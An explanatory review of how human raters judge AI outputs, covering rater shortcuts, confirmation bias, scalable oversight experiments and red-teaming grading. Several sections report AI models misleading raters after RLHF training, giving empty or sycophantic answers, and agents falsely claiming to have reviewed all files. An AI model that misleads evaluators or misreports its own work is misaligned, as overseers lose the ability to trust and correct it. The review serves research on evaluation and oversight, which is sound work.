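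Some rating work pays much better. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour in December 2026, though advertised rates aren't earnings. A good rate doesn't make the work secure. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI to replace them, follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. Mercor, a data company, paused her first project two days after she started, then cancelled it. When it offered her work grading chatbot conversations, with a Sunday evening briefing 45 minutes later, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

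These accounts show why raters might cut corners, but not how much this changes their grades. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that there is little direct evidence on whether raters' working conditions affect the preferences they record. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning raters different time limits or pay rates for grading the same answers.

### Asking a chatbot

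A rater who is short of time or knowledge can also ask a chatbot. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found significantly more AI-generated responses in surveys run after 2022 than in earlier ones. Use now varies widely between recruitment platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people and found signs of chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a platform for research participants, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

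Those figures are for written survey answers, so they don't measure how many raters consult a chatbot before choosing a grade. Raters have less typing to avoid than survey respondents, but they may have more reason to ask for help with an unfamiliar subject. Their chatbot use is also harder to detect. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, but a click on "safe" looks the same whether the rater or a chatbot made the decision.

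Xu and Malkin also tried asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These measures reduced chatbot use but didn't necessarily improve the data. People who would have used a chatbot to save effort may have found another way to save it.

When blind raters privately use chatbots, suggested labels also look less influential than they are. If 30% of the blind raters in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs had consulted a similar chatbot, and followed it as often as the assisted raters followed the labels, the measured loss of accuracy on the machine's errors would have been 35 percentage points instead of 50.

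### Disagreement that isn't carelessness

Careless grading and honest disagreement can produce identical totals. Suppose 60% of raters call a rude joke acceptable and 40% call it harmful. The raters may hold firm views, or each may be choosing at random with a 60% chance of picking "acceptable". Asking them to grade the joke again would distinguish these cases. Raters with firm views would repeat their grades, while random ones would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

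Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such changes in two existing datasets. In one, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and some happened to score the same exchange more than once. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases where scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced one day and evasive another. Four looked like misreading or confusion about the task, and one looked like a sincere view that hadn't settled. These proportions don't apply to grades in general, because all 44 cases were picked for their inconsistent scores.

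In the second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues report that even people who passed attention checks were inconsistent in this way, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain it.

Repeating a question won't expose a shortcut that a rater uses consistently. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pick it again, so organisers also need to change the length or order of the answers while keeping the content the same. Repetition won't reveal that two raters understand the question differently, either. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still answer consistently. Interviews can reveal the difference, and clearer guidelines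 may fix it. If raters still disagree once they share a definition, they probably have different values.

Removing inconsistent raters is also risky. In the second dataset, these raters scored content about 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient. But someone who scored every request 100 without reading it would look strict, and would also look perfectly consistent on pairs of requests with the same meaning. A filter for inconsistency could keep that person and remove someone who had read every request but was unsure what to think.

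## Does checking a model's answer correct the rater's trust in it?

If raters take shortcuts because they are rushed and underpaid, paying them properly and giving them time to look things up might help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tried this with 106 freelancers in the UK. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers used new or reworded questions so that nobody could find the answers by pasting a question into a search engine.

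For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4 (June 2023 version) and gave new probabilities. Participants were warned in the instructions that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using a chatbot, and gave their last probabilities. A random half of the participants also had six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

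Participants with the research questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have scored just as well by accepting every answer. Together they did nearly 1,700 hours of research, if everyone kept to the 20 minutes.

It was possible to research the questions without AI. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe ten more people who worked without any AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among people who saw the answers, as expected if most of them relied on the same source. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

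### When finding nothing counts as support

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after 20 minutes of research. This happened even on the twelve questions where GPT-4 was wrong, so on those questions checking moved them further from the truth on average. The odds they gave its answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right, which suggests they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

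The participants' notes help explain why. One, after researching a question about hearsay, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and concluded it must be correct. A third did not really understand the legal question and sided with the AI because it was usually right.

Failing to find a contradiction can be evidence that an answer is right, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose a rater starts out 75% confident, and the search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. A rater who finds nothing should then be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%, confident. For 90% confidence to be justified, the search would have to expose two thirds of wrong answers.

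By the same arithmetic, the rater in this example would end up 79% confident in four fifths of the wrong answers and 0% confident in the rest, an average of 63%. Someone who starts with the right level of confidence and weighs the evidence correctly will never, on average, become more confident in wrong answers, however poor the search. The participants did, so either they misread the evidence or they started with too little confidence. The second explanation is possible, since a person who knows nothing about surgery could reasonably be 75% confident in a model that is right 75% of the time. In that case, some of the rise was justified by GPT-4's record, but that part had nothing to do with what they found online.

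Recchia and colleagues favour the first explanation and call it confirmation bias. On their account, participants believed GPT-4 was probably right and became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. A rater could check the warfarin answer in the same way, confirming that rest and ice help a sore knee, that ibuprofen relieves pain, and that taking it with food is standard advice. Each search would make the answer look more reliable, even though none of them covered warfarin.

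### Why the research questions did not help

The research questions were meant to direct people to the weak points in GPT-4's answers. To see whether they did, Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the lists of questions for the twelve wrong answers. Every list had at least one question that seemed likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but only 39% of all the questions seemed likely to do so. Even among the questions GPT-4 had labelled "high priority", only 55% did.

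One list was for a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban. GPT-4 had chosen between the two options by comparing two verbs, and its top-priority suggestions were to look up those same verbs. It gave low priority to asking whether it had missed any Lojban idioms. This is a general problem with asking a model how to check its own work, because the model may overlook the same things in the list that it overlooked in the answer.

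The lists may even have made people's answers worse. People with the lists moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people without them, but less far towards its right ones. In the first wave of 67 participants, this left them slightly less accurate (72% compared with 74%). The difference disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, after the researchers introduced a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions. With groups this small, it's hard to know whether those changes were the reason.

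Even with the bonus, participants became more confident in wrong answers. Higher pay did reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, where mistakes were easy to see. Extra effort is less useful to someone who can't recognise a mistake in a legal argument.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, studied how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Participants answered four-choice exam questions from the MMLU test, either alone or after chatting with an Anthropic model. They were right 57% of the time alone and 75% with the model, whose own best score was 66%. Participants said it helped to ask about specific facts, and to clear the chat and ask again to see whether the model changed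 its answer.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer questioning was associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. The pattern was the same in a replication with a stronger model. This suggests a simpler strategy, in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the model's.

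Suppose a rater knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest. The model is right 65% of the time on both kinds of question.

| Correct answers | 40 questions the rater knows | 60 questions the rater doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 26 | 39 | 65 |
| Answer if you know, otherwise defer | 40 | 39 | 79 |

The combination easily beats both the rater and the model. The rater corrects 14 of the model's 35 errors, which looks like good supervision, but the rater already knew those 14 answers and didn't need to evaluate the model's. On the other 60 questions, the rater accepts all 21 of the model's errors.

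If the rater knows a share *k* of the answers and the model's accuracy is *m*, the strategy's accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, which is *k*(1 − *m*) higher than the model's alone. In the example, this gain is 14 percentage points. It would be two points if the model were right 95% of the time, and zero if the rater knew none of the answers.

This strategy could explain the whole gain on the exam questions. A person who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, which is what participants scored alone. Accepting the model's answer instead of guessing would raise the score to about 76% if the model was as accurate as when simply asked the questions (57%), or 80% if it matched its best score. Participants using the model scored 75%. These figures assume that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. If it does worse on questions they don't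 know, the strategy would raise the score less, and skilful questioning may account for some of the gain. The message counts are also inconclusive, since a hard question can lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer.

The second task in Bowman and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that people can check a model's work. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored at most 67% on its own. They could rarely have known the answer in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the length of the conversation. One useful check was to ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story.

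Both results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded the best performer on each task because that person did better alone than the model did. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn when to trust the model, a chance raters seldom get. Even so, with the model's help, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. When their combined votes reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the combined answer was right 81% of the time.

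Recchia and colleagues gave similar questioning tips to 192 people in a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5. Each person answered four questions, exactly one of which the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. After chatting with the model, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. On the questions the model had got wrong, they gave 72 correct answers out of 192, fewer than the 96 or so expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies, but looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong.

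### Models trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a chatbot for any answer that raters accept, whether or not it is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes mistakes harder to catch. They trained small models, based on Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward for story answers came from models that imitated human judgements. Programs earned a reward by passing two simple tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

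The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training, giving them three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. The outputs were hardly any more accurate after training, but the share that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, and their approval of wrong outputs rose even more.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
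|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Lack of effort does not explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the models were trained, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training. The trained models' wrong answers about the stories had more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

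A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the cause. They inspected the code and found that the training had cut each story off after about 480 tokens, or a few hundred words. In about 87% of cases, the shortened text did not contain enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story text. A model trained this way could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

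When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer Llama 3.1 the full stories and had it reason step by step, training on general preferences raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed only the full stories, accuracy barely improved, but they no longer saw the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, and the older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning may have contributed. They did not repeat the human study or retrain models on the other two rewards, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut off in training.

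The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because real raters can't read a long document to check every answer. That is a good reason to hide the story from a reward model that stands in for a rater, but a poor one to hide it from the model that has to answer the question. The results from human raters still show that people given the same amount of time can become much worse at spotting errors when the errors are more persuasive, but these results are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such errors.

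Other research is less direct, and its results are mixed. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that mislead without being false. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) recounts how a developer traced a chatbot's excessive agreeableness to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which came from users rather than raters with guidelines. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 people read texts about political issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive, but further training to favour the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing. The study measured changes of opinion, so it provides little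 evidence about whether people would accept a factual error.

### When the work would take a person a day

These experiments used mostly non-experts, short questions and models from 2024 or earlier. Recchia and colleagues caution that confirmation bias may be weaker in experts, who find answers easier to evaluate. A surgeon, for example, would know which complication to look up. But two-choice questions make one part of the job easier than it is in ordinary grading, because the rater can see the alternative. In ordinary grading, nothing on the screen would prompt a rater to wonder whether the warfarin answer should have recommended a different painkiller.

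Raters learn less from a check that finds no mistakes when the task is long. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, produces a market analysis that would take a skilled person a day. Each of its 40 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake anywhere ruins the conclusion. The analysis then has a 67% chance of being right (0.99⁴⁰). A rater who checks five steps perfectly and finds no mistake should raise that estimate only to 70% (0.99³⁵). A rater who feels that an hour of careful checking has confirmed the analysis is making the same mistake as the freelancers, with more of the work left unchecked.

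Raters can't rely on what they already know, because hardly anyone knows the result of a day's analysis in advance. To reach their own judgement before seeing the agent's answer, they would have to do the whole job themselves. Some long work is still easy to check, such as a formal proof, which a computer can verify however long it took to write. But with most reports and software, a rater has to decide which parts to examine, often with only the agent's own account as a guide.

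People may struggle to check an agent's work even with a complete record of what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants checking the work of an agent that operates a computer had a detailed list of its steps and summaries, but they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that reviewers may also adopt an agent's framing of a problem and check only whether the work fits it. In the market analysis, a rater might verify every sales figure without asking whether the agent had chosen the right market.

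An agent's account of its work can also be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used logs to check which files agents opened when reviewing a set of files. In 774 runs, the review was incomplete. According to an AI judge, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage in more than half of these runs and failed to mention the gap in others. A rater who relied on the agent's summary in those cases would not know that anything was missing. A log of opened files would reveal the gap in seconds, but it would not show whether the agent had understood the files it did open.

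## How do these effects change the results of red-teaming?

The raters described so far mostly judged answers to ordinary questions. In red-teaming, people called attackers try to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. A grader then decides from the transcript of each attempt whether the model's output breaks a policy and how much harm it could do. Developers often summarise the results as the share of attacks that worked. That share depends on the graders as well as the model, so it can rise or fall when only the grading has changed.

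A rater can recognize that an output breaks a policy and still misjudge how severe it is. If an attacker gets a chatbot to recommend ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin, a rater who doesn't know that the combination raises the risk of bleeding may agree that the answer breaks a rule against unsafe medical advice, but call it minor because ibuprofen is so commonly recommended.

### Who grades the attack

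Having attackers grade their own attacks costs least, because they have already read the transcript. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected almost 39,000 attacks on Anthropic's early chatbots from 324 US crowdworkers, who scored their own success from 0 to 4. The crowdworkers judged about 35% of their attacks successful.

Attackers who score their own attacks know what they were trying to get, so someone seeking dangerous advice about warfarin will recognise it in the third paragraph, where another rater might miss it. But attackers may also want to believe their attacks succeeded, or score hastily to get to the next task. These crowdworkers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and some reused the same attack with a word or two changed.

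Three other people then regraded each of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure. It rose to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's scores. The increase suggests that attackers used a slightly different standard, but it doesn't show whether they were too generous or understood their own attacks better.

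Ganguli and colleagues also used a machine grader. After each turn, attackers had picked the more harmful of two replies, and the researchers trained a model on these choices to score how harmless a reply was. The attackers' own scores showed no clear trend with the size of the chatbot, whereas the machine grader's scores suggested that chatbots trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. However, the researchers had trained those chatbots to score well with the same grader, and they acknowledge that good scores were to be expected. The chatbots may have become safer, or they may only have learned to write replies that this grader scores well.

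Later designs separate these jobs. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 attackers had 8,360 conversations with a Google DeepMind model. The attackers recorded whether they thought the model had broken a rule, then two other people graded each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their grades. Medical professionals graded the conversations that tested the medical rules, so the warfarin answer would have gone to someone likely to know about the interaction. Everyone was paid for their time, which removed the incentive to rush.

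If the two grades were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations before giving another grade. Reading the explanations helps when one annotator has noticed something the other missed, but a persuasive explanation can also sway the arbitrator when it is wrong. Weidinger and colleagues found that arbitrators typically weighed both arguments and gave reasons of their own. A comparison with arbitrators who graded without seeing the explanations would show how much influence the explanations had.

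Arbitration also can't catch an error that both annotators make, which is more likely if they rely on the same shortcut. Some disagreements don't go to arbitration at all, because "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one point apart. Agreement across all the grades was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes or no.

### Experts, crowds and the people under attack

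Some of this disagreement is about what counts as unsafe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 US raters to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They discarded the work of 19 raters for problems such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 provided far more opinions on each conversation than the usual three to five.

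The crowd's majority verdict still differed from an expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. If this had been a red-teaming exercise, the crowd would have reported a harm rate 26 percentage points below the expert's.

More raters would not have closed that gap, and automation bias can't explain it, because nobody was shown a machine's verdict. Some crowd raters may have taken shortcuts that the quality checks missed. The experts also knew the policy better, since they wrote the raters' guidelines. But the experts' labels may contain errors too, because one expert labelled each conversation and five others checked that label, a form of dependent verification that can miss mistakes.

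The group a rater belongs to can also matter. In the *STAR* project, members of the group that an attacker had targeted found a violation in 50% of the conversations testing for hate speech, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper gives two conflicting figures for the outsiders' combined rate, so the separate rates are safer to use.)

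Outsiders were also more likely to mention a refusal or a disclaimer when they judged that the model had broken no rule. This could be a considered view or a shortcut, like passing the warfarin answer because it ends by suggesting a doctor's visit. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, which people who don't hear them regularly are more likely to miss.

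Who the reviewers are affects the result, however many of them must object. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), a study of content moderation, compared pools of reviewers under several voting rules. Under every rule, the choice of pool affected how well women were protected from posts they considered toxic. The effect was largest when an objection from one reviewer out of five was enough to remove a post.

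### When a filter chooses what people read

Reading every transcript is expensive, so an organisation may use an automated filter to pick out the suspicious ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 transcripts are harmful. The filter flags 90 of them along with 495 harmless ones, and raters review only those 585.

One group of raters trusts the filter and confirms 95% of its correct flags and 40% of its false ones. Another group has grown tired of false alarms and confirms 70% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

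| | Trusting raters | Weary raters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts confirmed, out of 90 flagged | 86 | 63 |
| Harmless transcripts confirmed, out of 495 flagged | 198 | 25 |
| Harmful transcripts never reviewed | 10 | 10 |
| Reported harm rate (true rate 1.0%) | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Share of confirmed transcripts that are harmful | 30% | 72% |

The tired raters' figure is close to the truth only because the errors nearly cancel out. The filter and the raters together miss 37 harmful transcripts, and the raters wrongly confirm 25 harmless ones. Anyone who used the confirmed transcripts to decide what to fix would not know about the 37 missed ones.

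The trusting raters make errors of commission when they call a harmless transcript harmful because the filter flagged it. Missing the ten transcripts that the filter didn't flag was an error of omission, which the organisation made by treating "not flagged" as "safe". Better raters would not have caught those ten, because raters never saw them. Checking for such errors takes a lot of reading, since a random sample of 300 unflagged transcripts would have only about a 28% chance of including any of the ten.

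The two groups differ mainly in how much evidence they require before confirming a flag. Signal detection theory measures how well people tell two kinds of item apart with *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of harmful items they confirm, *F* is the share of harmless items they confirm, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. *d*′ is 1.9 for the trusting raters and 2.2 for the weary ones, so the groups are about equally good at recognising harm, even though one reports three times as much of it.

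This makes it hard for developers to compare versions of a model. If the trusting raters become weary between two rounds of testing, the reported rate falls from 2.8% to 0.9% even if the model has not changed. If the raters stay trusting and a new version produces half as much harm, the rate falls only from 2.8% to 2.4%, because most of the outputs they confirm as harmful are harmless.

The filter in this example finds 90% of the harm by sending raters less than 6% of the transcripts, which is better than many real filters do. *HateDay* (2024) tested publicly available models on a representative day of Twitter posts. When people reviewed the 1% of posts that a model flagged, they could find only 20–40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries. Finding more than 80% would have required reviewing at least 10% of all posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*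 (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.1, found most of the hate speech only by also flagging a great many posts that were not hate speech. Many of these were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Such posts look like hate speech at a glance, so a hurried rater might well confirm them.

The raters' confirmation rates in the example are invented, and there appear to be no direct tests that could supply measured ones. Neither Ganguli and colleagues nor Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned raters to see or not see a machine's verdict, so their results can't show how much automation bias affects red-team grades. The experiments with emissions figures and pupils' grades suggest that people would accept some false flags, but those participants were judging a number rather than a long conversation in which someone was trying to provoke the model.

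### Harm that raters seldom see

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. People missed 7% of the targets at the 50% rate, 16% at the 10% rate and 30% at the 1% rate, according to Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. One explanation is that people give up searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that they need more evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

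Professionals are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast cancer screening, clinicians missed a larger share of cancers when 1 in 100 cases had cancer than when half did.

Taking a majority vote among raters may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting makes the results worse when most raters miss an item, as it does when most raters accept a wrong label.

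Software that marks suspicious areas can add to the problem. Kunar had students look for tumours in mammograms, 10% of which contained one. They missed the most tumours in images where the software had marked nothing, although they knew the software could miss tumours. Raters who see a long transcript with risky passages highlighted could easily miss others that the software didn't highlight.

In the early red-teaming projects, graders judged a third or more of the conversations harmful. As models get safer, harm becomes rarer and raters may miss a larger share of it, which could make the models look even safer than they are. If harm fell from 10% of transcripts to 1%, and raters missed it as often as people in Wolfe's experiment missed equally rare targets, the reported rate would fall from 8.4% to 0.7%, so a tenfold improvement would look like a twelvefold one.

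A filter may partly offset this effect, because it raises the share of harmful transcripts that raters see from 1% to 15%. If Wolfe's figures are a rough guide, raters who read all 10,000 transcripts would find 70 of the 100 harmful ones, while raters who read only the 585 flagged ones would find about 76 of the 90 among them. The second group would never see the ten harmful transcripts that the filter missed, but would still find slightly more in total with far less reading.

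But people don't always miss the rarer kind of item. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies that an AI had passed on to humans. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% when half were smooth. They did worse on the common kind, apparently because they expected a more even mix and grew suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row. The participants weren't told what mix to expect, while the students looking for cancerous cells knew it in advance, which may be why the results differ. In the filtered queue, a rater who assumes that flags are usually right may start confirming harmless transcripts after a long run of rejections.

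Most of this research is about finding things in images, and it is unclear how far it applies to reading. The closest evidence comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants who had just seen the agent fail visibly resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that seeing a failure makes people more careful only briefly. If so, a rater who sees one harmful transcript in a hundred would be less careful for most of the day.

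### Coping with disturbing content

Red-team raters may have to read descriptions of abuse, violence and hatred for hours. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that attackers face added strain because they play a malicious user and help create the content. Some report guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Others cope well, and most of the crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' project said they enjoyed the task.

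Reviewers can cope by avoiding the worst material. Ganguli and colleagues let their reviewers preview a transcript and skip it. This is humane, but it can change the results. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts are disturbing. If 16 of those and 24 of the other 80 are harmful, the true harm rate is 40%. If reviewers skip 10 of the disturbing transcripts, 8 of them harmful, and nobody else grades those, the rate among the rest is about 36%. Giving the skipped transcripts to other reviewers corrects the count, but then the people least bothered by the worst material grade most of it.

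People can also become numb. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, an investigator who had at first felt physically sick later said, "I would happily eat sandwiches while doing it." A colleague worried about becoming "nonchalant and blasé". A numb rater might give lower severity scores, or might judge more accurately without the distress. Repeated exposure can also make people more sensitive, according to *HateBuffer* (2025), which tested ways of softening hate speech for moderators but did not measure either change.

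Skimming is harder to attribute to distress, because time pressure can also cause it. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* notes that moderators often have to decide in 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read 40 to 120 words in that time. The conversations in the *STAR* project averaged 16 turns, so a rater working at that pace would have to skim them even if they contained nothing upsetting.

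There is little evidence on whether any of this changes people's grades, because researchers have concentrated on workers' wellbeing. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* tested whether blurred or greyscale images were less upsetting. The researchers also asked participants about mistakes they thought they had made, but did not report the answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) proposes sending fewer cases to reviewers whose accuracy is declining, for instance through fatigue, but tested the idea only on simulated experts. If average severity scores fall during a long red-teaming project, the raters may have become numb or learned to apply the policy better, or the model may have improved. To show whether raters' standards have changed, the same raters would have to grade the same transcripts early and late in the project, without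 remembering them.

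## Which kinds of AI help make raters more accurate?

Seeing an AI's verdict can lead raters to repeat its mistakes, but an AI that has searched the web may also have found something they would have missed. Jain and colleagues' study at Google DeepMind is the fullest test of which parts of an AI's work to show raters. Over several waves of experiments, raters who could search the web judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The gold label for each sentence was the majority vote of three specially trained fact-checkers.

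### Sending people the uncertain cases

The machine grader was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and kept the runs that followed the required format, about 33 on average. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of the kept runs with that verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of 33 runs, its confidence was 91%.

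The machine was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave, individual raters working without it were right on 75.1%, and their majority votes on 84.7%. But people were more accurate than the machine where its own runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the machine was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's grades for those 280 sentences and the machine's for the other 1,638. This is confidence-based routing, which they call hybridization.

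- Extra correct grades = 280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30
- Gain in overall accuracy = 30 / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, even though people were less accurate than the machine overall. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

Routing also leaves many errors unreviewed. The machine got about 236 sentences wrong, but only 111 of them were among the 280 sent to people. It was more confident about the other 125, so they were not sent. If a machine grader confidently marks the warfarin answer "safe", routing means no rater will see it.

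### Evidence without a verdict

The second wave had ten groups of raters. One worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the machine's output, and one saw a debate, which consisted of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people, who spent roughly four minutes on each sentence.

The parts differed in how directly they pointed to an answer. The search results were lists of web pages with short extracts. The evidence consisted of the most relevant quotations, which a program had checked against those extracts. The reasoning explained what the evidence meant for each claim, and some groups also saw the verdict or the machine's confidence. The table shows raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for the conditions with the clearest figures.

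| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Machine's verdict right | Machine's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. (One caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but the text gives 67.3%, which also fits the separate scores for right and wrong verdicts.)

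Raters who saw the verdict with its reasoning gained the most accuracy when the machine was right and lost the most when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score did not prevent that loss. Raters who saw only the evidence gained less when the machine was right, but they did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The machine's quotations were real, so they could still be useful when its conclusion was wrong. For the warfarin answer, a machine might find a drug reference that mentions bleeding and still conclude that the advice is safe. A rater who saw only the quotation might draw the right conclusion.

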